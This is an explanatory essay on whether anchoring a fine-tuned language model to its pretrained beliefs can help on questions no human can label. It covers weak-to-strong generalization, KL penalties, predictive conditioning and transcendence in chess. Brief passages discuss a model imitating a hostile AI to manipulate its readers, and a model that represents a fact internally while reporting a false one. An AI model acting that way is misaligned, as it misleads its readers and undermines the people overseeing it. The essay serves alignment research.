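# Whether anchoring to pretrained beliefs can help on tasks beyond human knowledge

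## What anchoring is, and three meanings of "beyond human knowledge"

Anchoring means fine-tuning an AI language model while keeping it close to its state before fine-tuning. Developers mostly use it to stop a model from losing old skills as it learns a new one. It might also help with mistakes made by the people who supply training labels. A capable model can learn these mistakes along with the task, and the problem gets worse as models improve. Anchoring can help only if the earlier model contains something better than the labels. This is plausible for questions that some humans can answer, but disputed for questions that no human can answer, because the earlier model learned nearly everything from text that humans wrote.

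### How a student comes to learn its teacher's mistakes

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of human writing and adjust the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe this stage as estimating a distribution. A perfect estimate would match the frequencies in the text, and so would reproduce its errors. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since the most likely continuation of a question on an internet forum may be another question.

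Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as questions with good answers or film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". For each example, the training program computes a loss, which is large when the model gave the label a low probability, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the label's probability. It is computed the same way whether or not the label is correct. If the labellers keep marking sarcastic reviews as positive, the model with the lowest loss is one that marks them positive too, even if the base model could tell sarcasm from praise. Random labelling errors do less harm because they contain no pattern for the model to learn.

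A team at OpenAI turned this worry into an experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the fallible human and a larger one for a future system whose work people cannot check. The small model is the weak supervisor. The researchers fine-tune it on true labels, have it label a fresh batch of examples, and fine-tune the larger model, the strong student, on those imperfect labels. A second copy of the larger model gets the true labels, and its score serves as a ceiling. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

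$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

In one of their side experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. A classifier built on a stronger vision model reached 74.9% when trained on true labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 0.42.

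A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well with the bad labels as it would have with correct ones. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, scores 0, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out in a post on its own version of the experiments. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome with unlimited training data. With limited data, their students usually beat their supervisors. They favour the explanation that pretraining had already taught the students the task, so the labels only had to indicate which task was wanted. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds a similar idea into a formal theory, in which the student picks up the target task from the weak labels and keeps its earlier knowledge of other tasks.

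EleutherAI restates the point in terms of evidence and prior belief. The labels are evidence, and they fit the weak supervisor's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior probability on the truth. If that is right, training goes wrong when the accumulated evidence outweighs the prior, and anchoring is a way to preserve the prior's influence.

### Two ways of anchoring

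The more common method adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{label loss} + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

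The sum runs over the possible next tokens y. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very high value the model hardly changes. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "anchoring" for this term and sets λ to 0.05. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) has the simplest form, which adds the cross-entropy and the penalty at every token and takes the average. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the starting model in memory and compares its probabilities on the same text with those of the model being trained. The method can be used on very large models. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own product, describes fine-tuning a 744-billion-parameter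 model this way, with a weight of 0.1.

KL divergence is not symmetrical, and *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) distinguishes what its two directions measure. Suppose a question has two possible answers and fine-tuning raises the probability of one from 1% to 50%. With the base model's probabilities first, as in the formula above, the divergence is about 0.64 (using natural logarithms). With the order reversed, it is about 1.6. If fine-tuning instead cuts an answer from 50% to 1%, the two values swap. The order shown here therefore penalizes a model more for abandoning answers that were likely under the base model, while the reverse order penalizes it more for adopting answers that were unlikely. An answer that no human has written down would tend to be unlikely under the base model, so the reverse order would tend to penalize adopting it more.

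Neither version can tell a good change from a bad one. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned two small models on mathematics and programming and tracked 112 measurements of their other behaviour, such as refusals and truthfulness. As the weight on the penalty went from 0 to 0.5, the average change in those measurements fell from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points, and some of the changes that shrank had been improvements. (Their anchor was a model that already had some fine-tuning behind it, but the arithmetic is the same.)

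In a starker case, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on 100,000 medical exam questions. Its average score on medical tests rose from 31.4% to 35.7% without a KL penalty, but only to 31.9% with one. The training labels were the dataset's own answers, not a weak model's guesses, so the anchor was mostly blocking useful learning. An anchor need not always do this, since their full method, which also gives extra weight to labels the model already finds likely, reached 40.0% with a KL anchor.

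The other method leaves the fine-tuning alone and corrects it afterwards. Weight interpolation averages the parameters of the base model and its fine-tuned version, one by one:

$$\theta_{\text{anchored}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

When α is 0.5, a parameter that was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after it becomes 0.40. This averaging needs no further training. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) argues for it using image classifiers, and suggests an α of 0.5 when there is no better basis for choosing a value. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) does the same for language models, combining base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. It mainly uses a variant that averages along a curve, but reports that the straight-line average behaved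 similarly.

The formula is equivalent to averaging the two models' outputs only when fine-tuning has changed nothing but the last, linear layer. In general, a network's outputs do not depend linearly on its parameters, and Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging all the layers of two networks typically gives a network no better than an untrained one. Averaging a base model with its fine-tuned version is an exception, apparently because the two share most of their training history.

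A KL penalty limits changes to the model's outputs, but only on text that comes up in training. It doesn't limit how far the parameters move or how much the answers to questions outside the training set change. Weight interpolation moves every parameter back toward its pretrained value by the same fraction, regardless of how that affects any particular answer.

### What a model's "belief" is

In anchoring, a model's belief is the probability it gives to an answer. The probabilities a base model gives before any fine-tuning are its pretrained prior. There is some reason to take them seriously. Hu and colleagues measured calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the base version of Google's Gemma-3-12B had a calibration error of 0.02, where 0 is perfect. After instruction tuning, the error rose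 to 0.53 and accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. Interpolating between the two versions restored much of the lost calibration. But people know the answers to these questions, and good calibration on them doesn't guarantee good calibration on questions that nobody can mark.

Another difficulty, which Wagner and Abend stress, is that a base model's probabilities are about text, and what people write is not a fair sample of what is true. They cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A model also divides an event's probability among the different ways of wording it, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads".

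Asking the model for an estimate is a different measurement, and *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) notes that a model's stated estimate need not agree with how it continues a sequence of outcomes. How much this matters seems to depend on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying belief from many of its responses, then checked how much of that belief a single stated probability could capture. The single number accounted for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance in the best models, but was a much poorer summary for weak ones.

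One can also look for knowledge inside a model rather than in its outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from a model's internal activations whether a proposed answer was correct. They counted how often each way of scoring answers put a right answer above a wrong one. Across three models, the probe did better than any score based on output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. Information that a model holds but does not show in its ordinary answers is called latent knowledge. A KL penalty acts on output probabilities, so any protection it gives latent knowledge is incidental.

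### Pooled, implied and absent knowledge

"Beyond human knowledge" can mean at least three things, and the case for anchoring looks quite different under each.

Pooled knowledge is what many authors know between them and no single one knows. Suppose several thousand people who take the same drug mention, on separate forums, whether it disturbed their sleep. Each of them knows about one case. The overall rate is in the text although nobody has worked it out, and a model that fits the text closely could carry something near it in its probabilities. (Near it, at best: people who slept well have less reason to post.)

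Implied knowledge follows from what humans have written, but no human has drawn the conclusion. In the standard example, one group of papers in the 1980s reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of researchers hardly read each other's work. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, combined the published findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

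Absent knowledge does not follow from existing text, and getting it takes a new search, experiment or computation. For example, the astronomy literature does not contain the mass of a planet that no telescope has detected, so a model cannot learn it there.

The line between implied and absent knowledge is not sharp. A proof of an open conjecture follows from axioms in any textbook, but finding it may take an enormous search, which in practice makes it like the planet example. Much of the disagreement over anchoring comes from people having different examples in mind. A base model will seem like a store of things no individual knows to someone thinking of the forum posts, but anyone thinking of the planet will wonder what there could be to anchor to.

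The original weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks mostly don't test knowledge beyond humans in any of these three senses. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss "pretraining leakage", the problem that their student models had probably seen questions much like the test questions during pretraining, with human-level answers attached. They suspect that superhuman knowledge, which no text displays directly, would be harder to elicit.

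The question is whether keeping a model close to its pretrained beliefs can improve its answers on tasks where no human can supply the right label. One view is that it cannot, because a model trained on human text learned what humans believe, and anchoring preserves their errors. Others think it can help, because predicting what many people wrote takes more knowledge than any one of them had, and that extra knowledge is worth protecting. A more limited claim is that anchoring can keep bad labels from destroying useful knowledge the base model already has, but cannot add to it. Some hold that anchoring does harm on such tasks, because it restrains the model from moving away from its old probabilities, which it must do to find new answers.

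## The case that a model trained on human text stops at human beliefs

People who doubt that anchoring can help beyond human knowledge point out that pretraining scores a base model on how well it matches what people wrote, errors included. If writers disagree about a question, the model with the best score reproduces the spread of their answers. There is no particular reason to expect that spread to favour the correct answer when none of the writers knows it.

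### When nine authors in ten share an error

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and nine in ten of the authors who address it give the same false one. Let q be the probability that a model gives to the falsehood. Its average loss on these texts is

$$L(q) = -0.9 \log q - 0.1 \log (1-q)$$

The loss is lowest when q is 0.9, at about 0.33 (using natural logarithms). A model that gave 0.9 to the truth would have a loss of about 2.08, and further pretraining would push it back towards the falsehood. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) counts this among the built-in limits of language models, which can give a common false statement a higher probability than a rare true one.

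Anchoring then defends the error. If the KL penalty puts the base model's probabilities first, cutting the falsehood from 0.9 to 0.1 costs 1.76, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 costs only 0.14. Correcting the mistake is about twelve times as expensive as becoming nearly certain of it. (In the reverse order the first cost is the same and the second is only 0.07.) With the base model first, and if fine-tuning can set the probabilities for this question freely, the total loss is lowest at a weighted average of the labels and the base model:

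$$q_{\text{anchored}} = \frac{q_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \, q_{\text{base}}}{1+\lambda}$$

Here q_labels is the share of labels that give the falsehood. If every label is correct, the anchored model gives the falsehood a probability of about 4% when λ is 0.05 (the weight that Zhu and colleagues used), which does little harm, and 45% when λ is 1. But the labellers may well share the common error. If nine in ten of them do, the probability is 90% whatever λ is. An anchor corrects bad labels only where its errors differ from theirs, and on this view they often won't, because humans wrote both the labels and the pretraining text.

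The example's figure of 0.9 is an average over all authors, but a language model predicts each text from what came before it. If the authors who are right mostly write in specialist journals, a good predictor gives the falsehood a high probability on a general forum and a low one partway through a journal article. Anchoring would preserve both predictions. The example also works only if the wrong authors agree. If they were split evenly among twenty wrong answers, each would get 4.5%, and the truth, at 10%, would be the model's most probable answer.

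Neither point helps with a question that every author in the training text either got wrong or didn't address. No context in that text leads to the right answer, so a user would have to prompt the model to imitate an author better than any who contributed to it.

### Prompting for an author who does not exist

A main subject of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) is what happens when someone tries this. The paper treats a base model as predicting the output of a "camera", meaning the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, from people writing things to a developer's programs collecting and filtering them. Prompting the model amounts to supposing that a text with a certain beginning turned up in the collection. An ideal predictor then continues the text in the most probable way, which depends on who would have written it.

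Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend). The model continued with text saying that there was, unfortunately, no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what an article with that title would contain. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is an AI safety research group), the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution and described the report's contents but didn't give a solution. They note that a reader can't tell from such a text whether it is the model's best attempt. GPT-3.5 was weak by current standards and had already been fine-tuned, so these samples illustrate the argument but don't test it.

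The argument is ordinary Bayesian inference. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that for every genuine solution to a famous problem there are 1,000 mistaken papers, hoaxes and stories with the same title. Given only the title, the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a genuine solution, so a good predictor will usually continue with one of the others. More evidence in the prompt can change this. If an expert's endorsement is 100 times as likely to accompany a genuine solution as a false one, one endorsement cuts the odds to 10 to 1 against, and a second, independent one makes them 10 to 1 in favour. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding evidence of this kind, such as news reports and cryptographically signed testimonials. This works less well on harder tasks, because a solution that no person could have produced is so unlikely that forged endorsements become the more likely explanation.

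Dating a prompt 2050, when researchers will presumably know more, may not get a model past present human beliefs, because a predictor may treat the prompt as a present-day text about the future. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, even if it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues propose training on text in date order, or attaching a date and web address to every document, so that a model could learn to treat a future date as the real date of the text.

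Superhuman text is also likely to have been written by a machine. "Conditioning Predictive Models" compares an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990, when the players were probably exceptional humans, with one from 2022, when at least one player was almost certainly a computer. The concern is safety, since a model that imitates a hostile AI could produce text that manipulates its readers. The paper concludes that prompting can safely draw out, at most, what some conceivable person or group could do.

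This limit is about safe use, and it weakens the case for a human ceiling. A predictor has to find moves that no human would find to continue a computer's chess game well. When a prompt indicates that the author is a superhuman machine, the most probable continuation is no longer what a human would write, and the model's own skill limits the quality of its output.

The conditioning argument also rests on the assumption that a model might have abilities beyond any author's. According to this argument, predicting present-day text will not bring out those abilities if nobody today could plausibly do the task. The argument is therefore about getting knowledge out of a model, and it leaves open how much knowledge the model has.

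This argument still counts against anchoring, because Hubinger and colleagues treat fine-tuning, with or without a KL penalty, as another possible way of conditioning a model. On this reading, training labels are evidence about who is answering, and labels with typical human mistakes suggest that the answerer is human. An anchored model starts from the base model's assumptions about authors, including that hardly any are better than the best humans, and anchoring makes those assumptions harder to change with contrary evidence.

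### The novelty horizon

Kimuya and colleagues try to turn the limit into a formal bound. They describe what a model knows by the date of its latest training text, the region that its training examples cover, and the conditional probabilities it has learned. A task lies beyond the "novelty horizon" if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It requires an output outside the convex hull of the training examples. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all.
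- It requires causal reasoning that the learned probabilities do not encode.
- It concerns information that first became available after the latest training text.

The definition then equates tasks beyond the horizon with tasks the model cannot reliably perform, but no proof connects the two. The reason given is that a language model is a statistical interpolator that cannot extrapolate, which is the point in dispute.

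The causal condition is nearly true by definition. Learned probabilities determine everything a language model outputs, so it fails at tasks for which they are inadequate. The condition provides no way to identify those tasks in advance. The condition about dates is too broad, because it also covers the time of tomorrow's sunrise. That time is observed only after training ends, but a model can work it out from old astronomical tables. Kimuya and colleagues narrow this condition in their explanation, where extrapolation fails if later events depart from past patterns. How often new scientific results depart from past patterns is an empirical question.

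The convex hull condition makes a more substantial claim, but an older result had already undermined it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. In the limit of many dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the convex hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds

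$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 11 trillion points. Most real test images also fall outside the hull of the training images, yet neural networks classify them well. The researchers ran standard image collections through a trained neural network and kept 30 of its 512 internal features, chosen at random. Even in 30 dimensions, the hull of the training images contained only about 14% of the test images of handwritten digits, 1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, and none in CIFAR, another photograph collection.

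According to Kimuya and colleagues, a modern language model typically represents each token with between 512 and 8,192 numbers. In a space of that size, nearly every new sentence probably falls outside the convex hull of the training data, including sentences that models handle easily. The theorem applies only roughly to text, which isn't scattered evenly through a ball. The work on images shows that the convex hull doesn't mark the limit of what a model can handle, but it doesn't show that models can extrapolate to anything, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones.

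Kimuya and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write a program that simulates measurements of a short circuit containing diodes, and compared the output with measurements from a real circuit. One prompt gave only the nominal voltages and currents, and another gave the full laboratory procedure. At the 2.5-volt setting, the real circuit averaged 0.91 volts and 8.5 amperes. The simulation from the first prompt averaged 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, and the one from the second averaged 0.05 volts and 4.9 amperes. Both simulations were clearly wrong, and the model failed in other ways when it had to output the numbers directly.

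The paper's most prominent finding is weaker. In the simulated data, the recorded resistance differed from voltage divided by current by only about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with 6 × 10⁻³ in the real data. Kimuya and colleagues take this as proof that the model could not represent voltage and current as separate noisy measurements. But the simulation calculated resistance by dividing voltage by current, so the difference would be almost zero even if both measurements contained realistic, independent noise. The paper also gives the guided simulation's overall fidelity score as zero in the abstract but as undefined in the results.

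The experiment used one model and one circuit, with no human-written simulation for comparison, so its result could reflect either a limit of language models or the difficulty of guessing how a particular circuit behaves without touching it. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its abstract and doesn't claim that language models can never generate novel data.

A real bound does exist, but it is a different one. Let X be an unknown fact, T the training text, and M the trained model. If the model gets information about X only through the text, the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, gives

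$$I(X; M) \le I(X; T)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Training cannot add information about X that the text lacks. For the mass of a planet that no telescope has detected, the text supports little more than a guess based on other planets, so an anchor can preserve nothing better than that guess. This is a strong result for absent knowledge, at least when getting it takes an observation.

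The inequality does not limit implied knowledge in the same way. A theorem that follows from published axioms has no remaining uncertainty in this sense, even if nobody has proved it, and a model needs only computation to derive it. Pooled knowledge is in the text by definition. The bound depends on what the text contains, which can be more than any of its authors believed.

### Using a fact without stating it

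Some people in online forum discussions accept that a pure predictor gives only answers that humans would write, but argue that it could use facts no human knows to produce those answers. In the extreme case, a predictor might simulate every atom in the universe up to the moment an author wrote a sentence. It would contain every fact about the universe and still output only what the author wrote.

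In a less extreme version of the earlier example, suppose nine in ten authors who discuss a drug wrongly write that it has no effect on sleep. People who take it may still post at four in the morning or complain of tiredness without connecting this to the drug. A predictor that represented the drug's real effect would predict those posts better. But it would still give a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the drug has no effect, because that is how often people who discuss the subject write it.

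The prediction objective therefore determines what an ideal predictor outputs, but not what it has to represent to produce that output. Hubinger and colleagues expect capable models to represent much of the world, since what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. (The stronger claim that prediction requires knowing more than the writers did is a separate argument.) They also borrow an example of how a system could represent a fact without stating it. The system predicts the picture from a security camera in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place, the correct prediction is a picture of the diamond, even if the system represents the theft internally.

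None of this shows that a real model holds such facts. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that representing more of the world improves prediction by smaller and smaller amounts, and they expect models to represent distant matters more coarsely than an author's immediate surroundings. Representing a fact that leaves no trace in any text doesn't improve prediction at all. A model might also learn a simpler substitute for a fact, such as an association between the drug's name and the word "tired", which would improve its predictions without amounting to knowledge of what the drug does.

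A predictor might still reveal such a fact indirectly. Someone could have the model write thousands of posts by imaginary users of the drug and count the complaints about sleep. The effect might show up in that count even though a direct question gets the usual denial.

This has both good and bad implications for anchoring. A KL penalty applied to the direct question helps preserve the denial, because teaching the model to report the drug's real effect means lowering the 0.9, which the penalty discourages. Weight interpolation would also tend to pull the answer back and reverse whatever internal changes had helped the model give a better one.

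## The case that predicting human text takes a model past its authors

The argument that a model can surpass the people it learned from starts with the fact that human writing contains records of events as well as opinions. To predict the records, a model has to match what happened, even if no author understood it.

### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The best-known version of the argument comes from Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One of his examples is a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function converts a text into a short string of characters, and a good one makes it practically impossible to recover the text from the string. Anyone can make such a list by choosing each text, computing its hash in a fraction of a second, and writing the hash down first. A language model reads from left to right, so it gets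 the hash first and can predict the text only by cracking the function. A list of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it, poses the same problem.

Yudkowsky's examples show that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it, though he doesn't expect GPT to factor large numbers. Prediction can also be harder for ordinary writing, such as a news story or the results section of a scientific paper. The writer only had to observe what happened and report it, but a model has to predict it from the preceding text.

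*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), a newsletter article for general readers, applies this to doctors who write case histories of a disease they don't understand. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that half the patients develop a fever. A model with no other clue gives fever a probability of 0.5, and its average loss on that entry is about 0.69. Suppose also that half the patients have handled bats, and that 90% of them develop a fever, compared with 10% of the others. A model that has learned this pattern has an average loss of about 0.33, even if no doctor has noticed it. The entries depend on the disease and not on what doctors believe about it, so learning the truth improves the model's predictions, whereas it made them worse in the example where nine authors in ten shared an error.

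*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s but never found the laws of its motion. A model would predict his next entry better if it could work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky.

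Yudkowsky extends the argument to mistakes. He distinguishes making an error from predicting which error someone else will make, and compares a good predictor to an actress playing a character less capable than herself. This part of the case is weaker, because nobody can predict a random slip, and the easiest way to predict a systematic one may be to run the same faulty reasoning that produced it. He also points out that people may spend hours on a passage, whereas a model gets a fixed number of computing steps to predict each token. That limit makes prediction harder than writing, but it is also a reason to expect models to fail at it.

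The argument shows that the training objective doesn't cap a model at human ability, but not that real training takes a model past it. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky says he is arguing against the claim that imitating human text can't produce abilities humans lack. One commenter there objects that, given realistic limits on size and training data, there is no reason to think current architectures could predict well enough to need such abilities. Critics have imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing about codebreaking. How hard a task is to do perfectly is therefore weak evidence of what a learner far from perfect has learned.

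Even a perfect learner would also be limited in what it could predict. A comment under the forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* proposes training a model on scientific papers up to 2010 and asking it to continue from titles dated 2020. Someone replies that the earlier papers don't determine the properties of a bacterium that nobody had discovered yet. But a model still lowers its loss by correctly predicting whatever it can piece together. Both points seem correct, so the prediction objective rewards a model for working out what its training text implies, but can't supply information missing from that text. How well models forecast real research results is an empirical question, and there is separate evidence on it.

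### What a model of planetary motion learned

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built something close to the Brahe example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems that were not in its training data. To test whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, they fine-tuned it on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A model that already represented force should generalize correctly from a few examples, but this model's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data. They conclude that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

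*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to the model's design. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so neighbouring positions started training as unrelated symbols. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the model represented positions too roughly to compute distances reliably, so it couldn't reliably compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the training sequences, which made the model less prone to compounding its own small errors. The model then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces internally.

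All these models learned by predicting orbits, but what else they learned depended on how the researchers presented the data and how far back the model could look. This weakens the step from "better prediction would require understanding" to "training will produce understanding". A model could still surpass the author of its data, since Brahe never discovered the ellipses and a model that fits them has gone further than he did. But that model had clean simulated data in quantities that no astronomer's journal could supply. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges the orbit result and limits its own claim to what is possible in principle.

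### Averaging out errors

A model might also do better than its authors by putting together what they know separately, even if it sees nothing that all of them missed. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways to do this: averaging out errors, choosing the right expert for each question, and combining different experts' knowledge. They test each with simulated experts. They take a real network of facts, replace the names with invented ones so that no pretrained model can know the answers, and give each expert its own partly corrupted copy. The experts then write paragraphs of simple statements. The researchers fine-tune a small language model on these paragraphs and measure how many of the true facts it can complete.

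Averaging works only if the errors don't cluster around the same wrong answer. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* retells the classic example, a 1906 competition to guess the weight of an ox. The median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Having a language model give its most likely answer can have a similar effect to taking the median.

Suppose each author finds the best move in a chess position 40% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among six inferior moves, at 10% each. A model that predicts these authors perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4. If it samples a move from its probabilities, it plays as well as one author. If it always picks the most likely move, it is right every time, even though the authors choose that move less than half the time. But if 45% of the authors' choices fall on one wrong move and only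 40% on the best move, a model that always picks the most likely move is wrong every time.

Between these extremes there is a setting called temperature, written τ. Sampling at temperature τ changes a model's probabilities to

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they were. Lower temperatures move probability towards the answers that were already most likely, which is known as sharpening. In the two chess positions, the chance of playing the best move changes as follows:

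| Temperature | Errors scattered over six moves | 45% share one wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Mild sharpening helps slightly even when a wrong move is popular, because it removes the scattered errors first. Further sharpening favours the popular wrong move over the correct one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that sharpening is necessary in a simple setting, where each of k experts is equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect predictor's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score R is the average of their scores:

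$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so without sharpening the model never beats the best expert, however much data it has. With sharpening it can, if its most likely answers score better than the best expert does. This can happen even when all the data comes from one person. If that person knows the right answers but sometimes responds at random, a sharpened model of them makes fewer mistakes than they do.

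The simulations by Abreu and colleagues fit this closely. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, a model that always gave its most likely answer completed over 80% of the facts correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The simulations assumed that errors were independent, which is the hardest condition to satisfy on real questions. A commenter on the ox post asks why bias shared by nearly everyone couldn't account for most human error.

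### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real people's errors. They took about a billion games played on the chess website Lichess in 2023 and trained three models, each only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. It learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

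To measure playing strength, the researchers had each model play 100 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at each of three levels, and computed a rating from the results. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. They repeated the games at temperatures from 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most likely move, up to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the model capped at 1000 at about 1450. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them, so the model capped at 1000 would easily beat any player whose games it had seen. The advantage over the training players appeared only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 didn't surpass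 its cap at any temperature.

Much of the improvement came from a few positions in each game. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%, so the model still usually played a different move at the lower temperature. Averaging can't remove errors that most players share or that the model adds itself.

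Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not like a player rated 2000 who does the same. In support, they looked at roughly 3,000 common positions for each cap and found that players' moves varied less when the cap was higher. Most positions after the opening occur only once in the data, so this measurement leaves out much of the game. Another possible explanation is that 1500, near where both successful models ended up, may be about as well as a network of this size can play without seeing the board.

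The model clearly outperformed everyone who produced its training data, but many people have chess ratings above 1500. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way provides no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Choosing the right expert

When most people share a misconception, a model can still do well if those who know better write more of the relevant text. Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two experts, a and b:

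$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here r is how well an expert answers question x, and g is the probability that a text on x comes from that expert. The condition requires that, averaged over questions, the expert who answers a question better is also more likely to write about it. The model can beat both experts only if this condition holds, though meeting it is not always enough.

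Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. If half the questions are about law and half about cryptography, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that reproduces the text exactly scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. It reaches 78% without sharpening, because it already answers questions about law mostly as the lawyer would. If both write equal amounts on everything, the model scores 60%. If each writes only 20% of the text in their own field, it scores 42%, worse than either of them.

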